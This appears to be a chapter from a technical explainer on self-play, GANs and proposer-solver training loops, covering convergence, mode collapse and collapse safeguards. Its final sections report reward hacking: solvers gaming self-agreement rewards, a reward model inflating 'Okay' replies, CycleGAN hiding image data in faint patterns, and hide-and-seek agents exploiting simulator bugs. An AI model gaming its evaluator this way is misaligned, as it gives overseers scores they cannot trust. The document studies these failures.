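*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to driving. Its simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. A single network with six million parameters controls all of them and learns from all their experience. Each road user receives rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh braking. The simulator varies the weights of these rewards, so some drivers are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic. When the network controls a road user,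 it receives only that road user's weights, so it has to cope with unpredictable neighbours.

A full training run simulates 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years, of driving in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues estimate a cost of less than $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the run. The simulation as a whole runs 360,000 times faster than real time, again because of parallelism: the network chooses actions for about 2.6 million road users at a time. This suggests that each one drives about seven times slower than real time once training updates are included.

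The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax) without training on any of them. All three are simulations, though nuPlan and Waymax use situations recorded on real roads. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax situations. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five of these were avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the situation began with a collision.

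In a longer test, the policy drove over 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison is weak because the policy controlled all the traffic in the test and every driver had settings that put safety first, while human drivers can't count on everyone around them to do the same.

As in Go, the policy needed a huge amount of experience. In one exercise, three streams of traffic had to merge into one without traffic lights, and all the cars managed this reliably only at the end of training, after 1.6 billion km.

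### Simulators that differ from reality

A fast simulator leaves out details, and a policy trained in it can fail where those details matter. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use their policy. At first their simulated cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds, so they added a limit on tyre grip. They also had to vary how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress even in another simulator, CARLA, which has more complicated physics.

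Differences between the simulators' rules also caused problems. The policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on CARLA's test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one policy and estimated that 84% happened when the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. CARLA counts this as a violation, but their own simulator did not.

The difference in scores does not isolate the effect of the simulator, because their two policies had 57 and 630 years of driving experience, far less than Gigaflow's 9,500, and their networks were about a tenth of the size. But more experience may not be enough. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that policies trained for 100 billion steps of self-play still did worse in traffic controlled by a different driving model. It credits Gigaflow's varied driving styles with reducing this problem.

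Making a simulator more realistic usually makes it slower. Most self-play driving policies receive a list of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but a real car must work these out from cameras and other sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a simulator that generates simple camera views but is still fast enough for large-scale training. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach and adds real data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had worked only in simulation and accept that this does not establish how well their policy would drive on real roads.

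### When the test takes a week

Where no simulator is good enough, the evaluator may have to be a laboratory. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next set. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. R&D World reports that this took six months, so a round took about a month on average.

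*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the experiments cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% from the best previous method's. Buntz (2026) cautions in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that AI was not solely responsible for the improvement.

The next table compares a check that takes a millisecond, such as running a very short program, with an experiment that takes a week. It counts only testing time. The last row uses AlphaGo Zero's first run of 4.9 million games, which is equal to 196 rounds of 25,000.

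| | One-millisecond check | One-week experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Results in a week, one test at a time | 605 million | 1 |
| Results in a week, 6,000 tests at a time | 3.6 trillion | 6,000 |
| Time for 196 rounds, with all the tests in a round done at once | 0.2 seconds | 3.8 years |

More robots can test more candidates in each round, but they can't shorten the experiment. A faster generator saves little time. If a model needs an hour to propose the next set and the experiment takes a week, making the model ten times faster shortens the round by about half a percent. The best way to save time is to need fewer rounds, which requires learning more from each one. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes an automated laboratory that found an improved enzyme in three rounds. The enzyme, which copies DNA, reduced sequencing errors by 37% compared with a commercial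 one.

### Tasks without a cheap check

Some tasks are hard to score reliably. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This "law" is a rule of thumb based on the history of deep learning, not a measured relationship. The law fits the language-model loops, which have concentrated on mathematics and code.

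People can sometimes do the slow part of checking in advance. Once someone has written good tests for a programming problem, a computer can run them on any number of attempts. This works less well for open questions, such as Wei's example of naming a Dutch footballer. A list of famous players would confirm some answers, but many others would still need research. A plan for reducing unemployment is even harder to check, because any change in unemployment may take years to appear and may have other causes. A trained evaluator could score the plan in seconds, but the loop would then produce plans that score well with that evaluator, which may not be plans that reduce unemployment.

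### Running out of useful problems

Even with a fast and reliable check, useful problems can run low. In training like SPICE's, a solver learns nothing from a problem if all eight of its attempts succeed. This happens on 66% of problems when each attempt has a 95% chance of success, and on 92% when each has a 99% chance. A proposer can supply harder problems, but only if it can find ones the solver sometimes gets right and the evaluator can still check.

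Self-play has a similar problem, because a skilled policy spends much of its time in situations it has already mastered. As Gigaflow's drivers improved, more of their experience was orderly driving along straight roads. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded samples in which an action turned out about as well as the system had predicted, which made up as much as 80% of the total. This made training faster, but the simulator still had to generate the discarded samples, so at the 80% rate it simulated five steps for each one the network learned from.

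## Why training can cycle or collapse

More attempts and faster checks help only if the updates improve the system over time. When both components learn, each can follow its own gradient correctly while the pair cycles or gets worse.

### Two learners that never settle

Take two players who each control one number. The first sets *x* and tries to make the product *xy* as small as possible, and the second sets *y* and tries to make it as large as possible. The equilibrium is at *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, where neither can change the product alone. The slope of *xy* is *y* for the first player and *x* for the second. If both take a step of size *η* at the same time, the new values are

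*x* − *ηy* and *y* + *ηx*.

Squaring these and adding them gives (1 + *η*²)(*x*² + *y*²), because the *xy* terms cancel. The squared distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of 1 + *η*² at every step. With *η* = 0.1, the distance itself grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, or 1.64 over 100 steps. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, moving farther from it as they go. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. With *η* = 0.05, the distance still grows by a factor of 1.28 over 200 steps.

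*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that a Wasserstein GAN reduces to this game if its generator and critic have one parameter each. The paper also analyzes alternating updates, which GAN developers usually use. The second player responds to the first player's new value instead of the old one, and the distance then stays within fixed limits but doesn't shrink. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) extends this result to games of the same type with many parameters. Simultaneous updates diverge at any step size, while alternating updates stay bounded if the steps are small enough.

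Extrapolation makes the players converge. Each player calculates where a normal step would take them both, computes the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to move from the original position. This takes two gradient calculations per update, although Gidel and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation because it reuses an old gradient. On CIFAR-10, their methods improved two measures of image quality by 4–6% over an earlier GAN.

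A penalty on the second player also damps the circling. Subtracting (*γ*/2)*y*² from that player's score pulls *y* toward zero without moving the equilibrium. Each method in the table starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 and uses steps of 0.1.

| Method | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous updates | 1.64 |
| Alternating updates | Between 0.98 and 1.03, however long training lasts |
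| Simultaneous updates with extrapolation | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous updates with a penalty (*γ* = 1) | 0.008 |

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses a similar example to explain why GANs circle. All the real data lie at 0, the generator puts all its output at one other point, and the discriminator is a straight line. The line tilts to favour the real side, which moves the generator toward 0. The tilt grows until the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The line then has to tilt the other way, and the process repeats.

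A Wasserstein GAN with a fixed number of critic updates per round also fails to converge here. When the generator crosses 0, the best critic's slope jumps from one extreme to the other, and the actual critic can't match it in a few small updates. The penalties R1 and R2, which R3GAN later used, solve the problem by pulling the discriminator's slope toward zero. Mescheder and colleagues proved that either penalty makes training converge under certain conditions, provided it starts close enough to the equilibrium.

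The example probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary GANs. On simple two-dimensional data, R1 and R2 gave only slightly better results than no penalty. The difference was larger for complicated images. Training on photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 categories or on large portraits quickly led to mode collapse without a penalty, but stayed stable with R1.

### Cycles and forgetting in games

Game programs can cycle even if each training run finds the best possible response. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors and always trains against its latest version. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new version always beats the one before it, yet the fourth is identical to the first. The program can also lose the ability to beat earlier versions, as when the scissors version loses to rock, which the paper version could beat.

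Board games can have such cycles too. *JiangJun* (2023) reports them among successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program for xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Silver and colleagues saw no cycles in AlphaGo Zero, so self-play can avoid them, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Training against past opponents

The oldest remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a program keeps a count of its own past moves, finds the move that does best against those proportions, and adds it to the count. If it starts with rock and switches whenever two moves tie for best, its first ten moves are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock and paper.

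The newest choice still cycles, but the record now holds four rocks, three papers and three scissors. The best response to a player who mixes moves in these proportions is paper, which gains an average of 0.1 points per game. The best response to any single version of the program gains a full point. As the record gets longer, its proportions approach equal thirds. The program therefore has to play the average of its past choices rather than the latest one. Averaging also works in the *xy* game, where alternating updates keep circling but the average of all their positions approaches the equilibrium.

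In chess or StarCraft, nobody can list every strategy and look up the best response. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues describe in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), train a neural network to find one. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a single policy that moves at random.
2. Choose how often each policy in the collection should serve as the opponent, for example by computing a Nash equilibrium among them.
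3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the collection, simulate games between it and the others, and record the average results in a table.
5. Go back to step 2.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this method avoids the cycle. If it starts from rock instead of a random policy, the first new policy is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so the next policy is scissors. The table now contains all three moves, and the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can do better than break even against that mixture, so the process stops. If step 2 always chose the latest policy, the method would be ordinary self-play and would cycle. The drawback is that each new policy has to play all the old ones, so a collection of 100 policies already has 4,950 pairings.

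AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of opponents. Its main agents played against themselves and against stored versions of all the league's players, and they faced the hardest opponents more often. Other players, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses, some in the current main agents and others in the whole league. DeepMind stored copies of the exploiters in the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them. An exploiter could be useful even if it played poorly overall, because it only had to exploit a particular weakness.

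A population is not the only remedy, as the Stratego program Ataraxos shows with its penalty toward random play.

### How much variety the opponents need

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed a general picture of where cycles occur, with a game's strategies arranged inside a spinning top. Height represents skill, and a higher strategy usually beats a lower one. Width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the upper end because few strategies are excellent, and narrow at the bottom because deliberately losing to everyone also takes some skill. It is widest in between, where many styles of play have different strengths and weaknesses.

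They proved that the cycles can be enormous. Suppose each player can send the other *n* bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Then, for any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down), including one long cycle, the game contains strategies that produce it. Each strategy uses its early moves to encode its own number, reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves, and then deliberately wins or loses as the pattern requires. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, which is enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

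No sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof doesn't show that training will run into such cycles. It also doesn't establish the spinning-top shape, which Czarnecki and colleagues instead found in experiments with nine games. *JiangJun* found a similar shape in over 10,000 xiangqi games between people.

Suppose a program keeps a fixed number of opponents and replaces one of them whenever it finds a strategy that beats them all. If rock is the only opponent, the program may replace it with paper, then scissors, then rock again, and can cycle forever. If the group contains rock, paper and scissors, nothing at that level of skill beats all three, so the next strategy has to come from a higher level. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that such training always makes progress in a simplified, layered version of the spinning top, as long as the group contains at least as many strategies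 as the lowest layer represented in it.

A program therefore needs the widest variety of opponents at middling skill and fewer as it approaches the top. Extra copies of the same opponent don't help. In rock-paper-scissors, training against ten players who always choose rock is no better than training against one. Many opponents differ only in how they lose, and adding them doesn't help much either. The exact number of opponents needed is harder to predict. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) tested the idea on real chess data and found that the smallest group that worked was not always the same size as the largest cluster of strategies that beat each other in cycles.

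### Mode collapse

GANs can cycle between kinds of picture in much the same way. In the earlier example with equal numbers of real cats and dogs, a generator that trains for too long against a discriminator that rates dogs higher than cats comes to produce only dogs. The best discriminator then rates a dog 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.333 and a cat 1, because cats now appear only among the real pictures. The generator's best response is to switch entirely to cats, and the ratings then reverse. The generator produces both animals over a long period but only one at any given time.

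This is mode collapse. With more kinds of picture, a generator may rotate through them or keep making only a few. This happens partly because an ordinary discriminator rates images one at a time. Each of a thousand identical dog pictures may look real, and the lack of variety affects the rating only after the discriminator has learned that dogs are too common.

The simplest way to measure mode collapse is to use data with known categories and count how many of them the generator produces, as Huang and colleagues did with their stacked digits. This count misses a lack of variety within a category, such as a generator that always produces the same dog, so researchers also look for near-duplicates. If a generator can produce *N* equally common images, a sample of about 1.18√*N* has an even chance of containing a repeat. A generator whose samples of 500 images contain a repeat half the time therefore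 has a variety of only about 180,000 images. FID and recall compare the variety of generated and real images more broadly.

Developers reduce mode collapse by updating the discriminator often enough to keep up with the generator and by adding penalties such as R1. They can also give the discriminator several images at once, so it can learn to treat a lack of variety as a sign that they are generated. None of these methods guarantees full variety.

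### What a data gate prevents

Proposer-solver loops can collapse more completely, because the system also produces its own training problems. In controlled experiments, Pu, Weng and colleagues (*Survive or Collapse*, 2026) separated two safeguards that such systems often combine. One is a data gate, which filters the self-generated problems before they are used for training. The other is a grounded reward, which depends on the real result of running the code.

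The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, both wrote short Python programs and predicted their output. The data gate admitted a program to training only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice, much like the filter in Absolute Zero. With the gate off, any response in a readable format could enter training.

The solver made 16 attempts at each problem. A grounded solver earned a reward for matching Python's output, while an ungrounded solver earned one for agreeing with its own other attempts. If ten of an ungrounded solver's attempts gave 7 and six gave 8, each 7 earned 10/16 and each 8 earned 6/16, whatever the correct answer was. The proposer earned more when the solver was less accurate. Accuracy was measured against Python's output for a grounded proposer, and against the proposer's own claimed answer for an ungrounded one.

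Pu and colleagues also created a simpler counterpart to the task, using a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number, so outputs are never ambiguous. The model had not learned the language in pretraining. The table shows the share of correct predictions on test problems for all seven configurations.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Data gate | Python accuracy | Twin-task accuracy |
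|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Ungrounded | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Ungrounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, every run that used the gate learned, and every run without it collapsed. Ungrounded solvers collapsed because they learned to give the same answer in all 16 attempts at a problem, which earns the maximum reward whether or not the answer is right. Within about 200 updates, their answers to each problem agreed almost completely and were almost always wrong. Grounded solvers collapsed because the proposer began to write programs whose output nobody could reliably predict, such as ones that depended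 on the random order in which Python lists the members of a set. Such programs make the solver less accurate, so the proposer's reward probably encouraged them.

The twin task, where the language itself prevents ambiguous outputs without the gate, supports this explanation. With the gate off, the two grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy, while both ungrounded solvers got worse. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is enough without the gate, but that holds only where problems can be ambiguous. Each accuracy in the twin task comes from 150 test problems, so a rise from 0.53 to 0.60 could partly be chance, but a fall to 0.18 could not.

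With the gate on, the ungrounded solvers surprisingly improved from 0.14 to 0.67, even though Python checked only that their problems were valid and gave no feedback on whether their answers were right. The model's most common answer was presumably often correct on clean problems, so training may mostly have made it use an ability it already had.

Pu and colleagues also found that, without the gate, an ungrounded solver collapsed in fewer updates when the proposer was grounded than when it was not. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner problems, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree, even on a wrong answer. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it compares the speed of two runs that both ended near zero, and in the twin task the solver with the grounded proposer finished with higher accuracy.

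### A leaky gate

A real filter will sometimes let bad problems through. To test this, Pu and colleagues made the gate admit a fixed share of the problems it would normally reject, with both roles ungrounded. At 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

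When the problems stay fixed, training seems to tolerate more errors. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which a checker that was wrong up to 15% of the time did little damage. In a proposer-solver loop, bad problems also change what the proposer writes next, which could multiply the damage. This harm would come from the loop itself, but the comparison is indirect because a checker's mistakes and bad problems are different kinds of error.

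A leak of 5% from the start did almost no harm. But when Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 updates and then introduced the same leak, accuracy was 0.481 at update 500, compared with 0.686 without the leak. The timing of the leak may matter, or results may vary a lot between runs. All the experiments used one starting model, and they don't report repeated runs.

A strict gate also didn't keep the solver learning indefinitely. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the training pool. The solver practised on old problems and then stopped improving.

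### Valid problems that teach little

Self-Guided Self-Play used Lean to verify every proof, a much stronger check than running a program twice, but its problems still degenerated when Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide. After about 4 million generated proofs and theorems, the proposer began to write long theorems that ended in chains of alternatives, such as "A or B or C". Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with under 10% of the original ones, and their conclusions were almost ten times as long. These theorems were hard enough to earn the proposer a reward, and the solver could prove many of them, but the practice didn't help it prove more of the original theorems.

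Only the quality of the problems collapsed. The solver without a Guide still did better than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. A data gate like Pu and colleagues' would have admitted these theorems because they were valid.

The solver's proofs can also lose variety. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a common training method, it soon gave almost the same proof at every attempt at a given theorem. It therefore proved each theorem either every time or never, and the proposer gets no reward in either case. Without reward, the proposer stopped improving, and the system did no better than a solver trained with CISPO alone. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on theorems it proves in at most half of its attempts.

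A proposer's questions can also look more varied than they are. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Zero, which penalizes its proposer for questions with similar wording in the same batch. But questions with different wording may need the same pair of equations, such as one about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits and one about the wheels of different vehicles. The penalty also ignores earlier rounds, so the proposer can return to old questions. The penalty fell during training, which suggested growing variety. But when GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar earlier ones, the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84% as training went on.

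R-Zero's average score on seven mathematics tests peaked at 49.1 and dropped to 42.9 after five rounds, almost back to the starting model's 42.6. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell much less, from 54.7 to 53.1, and stayed well above the starting 49.2.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Diverse, translates each question into a short program that would solve it, then compares the programs instead of the wording. It also stores past questions, penalises the proposer for writing similar ones, and mixes some old questions into the solver's training. Average scores rose for five rounds, reaching 52.6 for the smaller model and 56.5 for the larger. The smaller model reached only 49.6 without the stored questions, and 50.5 without comparing programs.

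These results suggest that false variety causes much of R-Zero's decline, but probably not all of it. Both R-Zero and R-Diverse train on majority answers, which can be wrong. R-Diverse also did not remove most of the repetition, and GPT-4o still classified 53% of its questions in the last round as repeats.

### Measuring progress from outside the loop

Success rate against a training partner isn't a reliable measure of absolute progress. It can rise because the partner has become worse, or because the learner has found a response that works only against that partner, as paper does against rock. It can also stay constant while the learner improves. In R-Diverse, each round's solver answered between 47% and 51% of the next round's questions correctly, but on 200 questions that Li and colleagues kept from the first round, accuracy rose from 47.5% for the starting model to 60.5% for the last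 solver.

Measuring progress requires a reference that training doesn't change. Developers can detect cycling and forgetting in a game program by testing it against a collection of earlier versions. A program that beats all of them may still share their weaknesses, so developers also need outside opponents, such as people or programs with a different design. The hardest test is an opponent trained specifically to beat a frozen copy of the program, which is how attackers found a weakness in KataGo. For GANs, the fixed reference is a set of real images. For language models, it can be a set of problems written by people, or the list of theorems that Bailey and colleagues tried to prove.

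The outside test also has to measure the right ability. When Pu and colleagues' gate let through 40% of the bad problems, the solver could no longer predict the output of Python programs, but its average score on a broader mix of tests was 0.329, slightly higher than the 0.313 it had before training.

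## How a generator satisfies its evaluator without doing what was intended

Training can run without cycling or collapsing and still teach a system something its builders did not want. The builders may want helpful answers or accurate maps, but the updates use only a score, so training reinforces any output that raises it. For example, ungrounded solvers earned full reward for agreeing with themselves rather than for being right.

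This is usually called reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines it for a single update. Let *J*_R(*π*) be the total reward that a policy *π* can expect under *R*, the reward used in training, and let *J*_R\*(*π*) be the total it can expect under *R*\*, the reward the builders intended. An update from *π* to *π*′ is reward hacking if

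*J*_R(*π*′) > *J*_R(*π*) but *J*_R\*(*π*′) < *J*_R\*(*π*).

Training never computes *R*\*. The builders usually can't write it down, or they would have used it in the first place.

### How updates find a gap

A generator can exploit a flaw in its evaluator without representing the flaw or aiming to deceive. Developers often train language models the way SPICE trains its solver, by reinforcing answers whose reward is above the average for answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus that average.

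Suppose the evaluator mistakenly adds 0.2 to the score of any answer that begins with "Okay", and the answers are otherwise equally good. If a share *p* of the answers begins that way, those answers have an advantage of 0.2 × (1 − *p*) and the others have an advantage of −0.2 × *p*. With *p* at 5%, the advantages are 0.19 and −0.01. The first is positive and the second negative for any *p* between 0 and 1, so the updates keep making "Okay" more common. For this to start, the model only has to begin an answer with "Okay" by chance now and then.

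*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model to write a counsellor's replies. The evaluator was a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they will prefer. In this case, clinical psychologists made the choices. During training, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a second experiment, on short stories, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In both experiments, the reward kept rising, while scores on separate tests of quality rose at first and then fell.

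A single "Okay" does no harm, and the reward model scored one reply at a time, so it could not penalise the repetition, much as an ordinary discriminator can miss mode collapse. But the decline still occurred when the reward model also received the policy's earlier replies in the same conversation.

### CycleGAN's hidden information

The evaluator's gradient can guide a GAN's generator to a flaw in the evaluator, even through changes too faint for a person to see, so the generator doesn't have to find the flaw by chance.

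In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found such changes in CycleGAN, a system that converts one kind of image into another. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, without labeling which map belonged to which photograph. One generator, *F*, turns a photograph *x* into a map, and another, *G*, turns a map *y* into a photograph. Two discriminators check whether the results look like real maps and real photographs.

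The discriminators alone would accept a realistic map of the wrong place. CycleGAN therefore also converts each image back and minimises the difference from the original:

‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖ + ‖*F*(*G*(*y*)) − *y*‖.

*F* was meant to draw the roads and buildings where they belong, so that *G* could reconstruct the photograph from them. But a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many photographs share the same correct map.

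Suppose two photographs differ only in one roof pixel, which is white (1) in the first and black (0) in the second. If *F* gives both the same map, *G* must return the same brightness *v* for that pixel both times. The two errors, |1 − *v*| and |0 − *v*|, add up to at least 1 whatever *v* is. Training can bring the total below 1 only by making the two maps different. A visible difference would make the maps look less realistic to the discriminator, but a very faint one can satisfy both parts of the loss.

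Chu and colleagues became suspicious because the reconstructions were too good. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the reconstruction had all the dots in the right places. They saw similar results with nearly every photograph and with other sets of images.

They first increased the local contrast of a generated map, which revealed a fine pattern in areas that had looked blank. The same treatment revealed nothing comparable in a real map. They then added random noise to the generated maps. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, which is invisible to a person, changed the reconstructions almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction. Noise that varied gradually across the map did little damage. Most of the information about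 the photograph was therefore in the fine pattern, not the visible map.

In another test, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a field in a photograph, in two places, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, *G* produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one of these changes to the map of a different photograph did not always produce a tree, so the meaning of the pattern seems to depend on the rest of the map.

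Researchers could choose a photograph and calculate a faint pattern that, when added to almost any map, made *G* produce that photograph. The pattern needed became weaker as training went on, which suggests that *G* was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals. *G* is part of the evaluator for *F*, because *F*'s loss depends on how well *G* can reconstruct the original photograph from *F*'s map. Letting *G* learn made the problem worse here, because both networks were trained to reduce the same reconstruction error, so *G* adapted to read the pattern rather than reject it.

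Training did not reward CycleGAN for secrecy, unlike networks that researchers have trained to encrypt messages. The pattern is probably faint only because a stronger one would have lowered the discriminator's rating. Real maps do not contain the pattern, so the discriminator could in principle have learned to reject it, but evidently it did not learn this well enough. Chu and colleagues suggested adding an extra channel to the map, where *F* could store the missing details openly, but left this for future work.

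### Hide-and-seek

In CycleGAN, the gap was in the loss. It can also be in the simulated world where a system trains, even if the reward measures exactly what the builders intended. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated players, called agents, to play hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly arranged walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

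Each game lasted 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent earned a reward. At each later step, the hiders earned 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents also lost 10 for going too far outside the play area, but no part of the reward depended directly on boxes or ramps. All the agents used copies of one policy. Their strategies developed in six stages.

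| Strategy | What the agents did | Approximate games played when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders ran away and seekers followed | Early in training |
| Forts | Hiders moved boxes together and locked them | 25 million |
| Ramps | Seekers used ramps to get into the forts | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them | 110 million |
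| Box surfing | Seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode it to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders locked all the boxes before building a fort | Later |

In a run that Baker and colleagues timed, ramp defence took 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, played over 34 hours at about 1,080 games per second.

Box surfing depends on a quirk of the simulator, which lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent stands on a box and holds on to it, the box moves too. The seekers that did this had found the hiders, so the reward was correct by the rules of the game. But the trick would be useless to a robot, which can't move a crate it is standing on without something else to push against.

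Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Quanta Magazine reported that they had predicted chasing and forts but not box surfing. OpenAI, where most of them worked, wrote that it had not known its simulator allowed some of the strategies. Agents found other flaws too, and some hiders escaped the play area behind a shield of boxes. According to Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*, hiders also permanently removed ramps by pushing them through walls at a certain angle.

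Some surprises were legitimate solutions. In another version of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, while the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This protected the food, so the builders had failed to predict the solution but not rewarded the wrong thing.

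Competition probably helped the seekers discover box surfing, because the hiders had locked the ramps and left the seekers no ordinary way into the forts. An opponent can also learn to block an exploit, as the hiders did by locking the boxes. But they learned this because surfing reduced their reward, and their training would have taught them to exploit another simulator flaw instead if that had worked better. The defence was also incomplete, since teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

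A smaller or simpler experiment might not have produced all this behaviour. Agents trained on smaller batches of experience never reached ramp defence, and only two stages appeared when Baker and colleagues removed the walls and fixed the positions of the agents and boxes. Even in the full version, a team that stopped training after 300 million games would have had no reason to suspect the flaw behind box surfing.

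### Optimising against a fixed reward model

Opponents in self-play change as training continues, but a reward model often stays fixed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can improve against a fixed reward model. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. While training a language model against one of the smaller models, they checked its answers with the gold model.

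At first both scores rose. Then the gold score fell while the small model's score continued to rise. For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d* × (*α* − *β* log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, *α* sets the initial gain, and *β* sets how quickly exploitation cancels it. The curve peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to zero at *d* = e^(*α*/*β*). A policy that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point therefore loses everything it had gained. The training score gives no sign of where that point is.

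Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the small reward model learned from. For example, longer answers might always be better in its training data, so it learns to reward length. The language model then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer helps. Random errors alone cannot explain the fall, because if the reward model's score were the true score plus ordinary noise, selecting for high scores would select partly for lucky errors, which would slow the improvement but not reverse it.

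Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A larger language model did not exploit the evaluator more, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. Their gold model was also an imperfect substitute for people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

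### Updating the evaluator

One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final gold score by *βd* log *k* if *α* and *β* stay the same in every round. A second round would add 0.69*βd*, but a fourth would add only 0.29*βd*.

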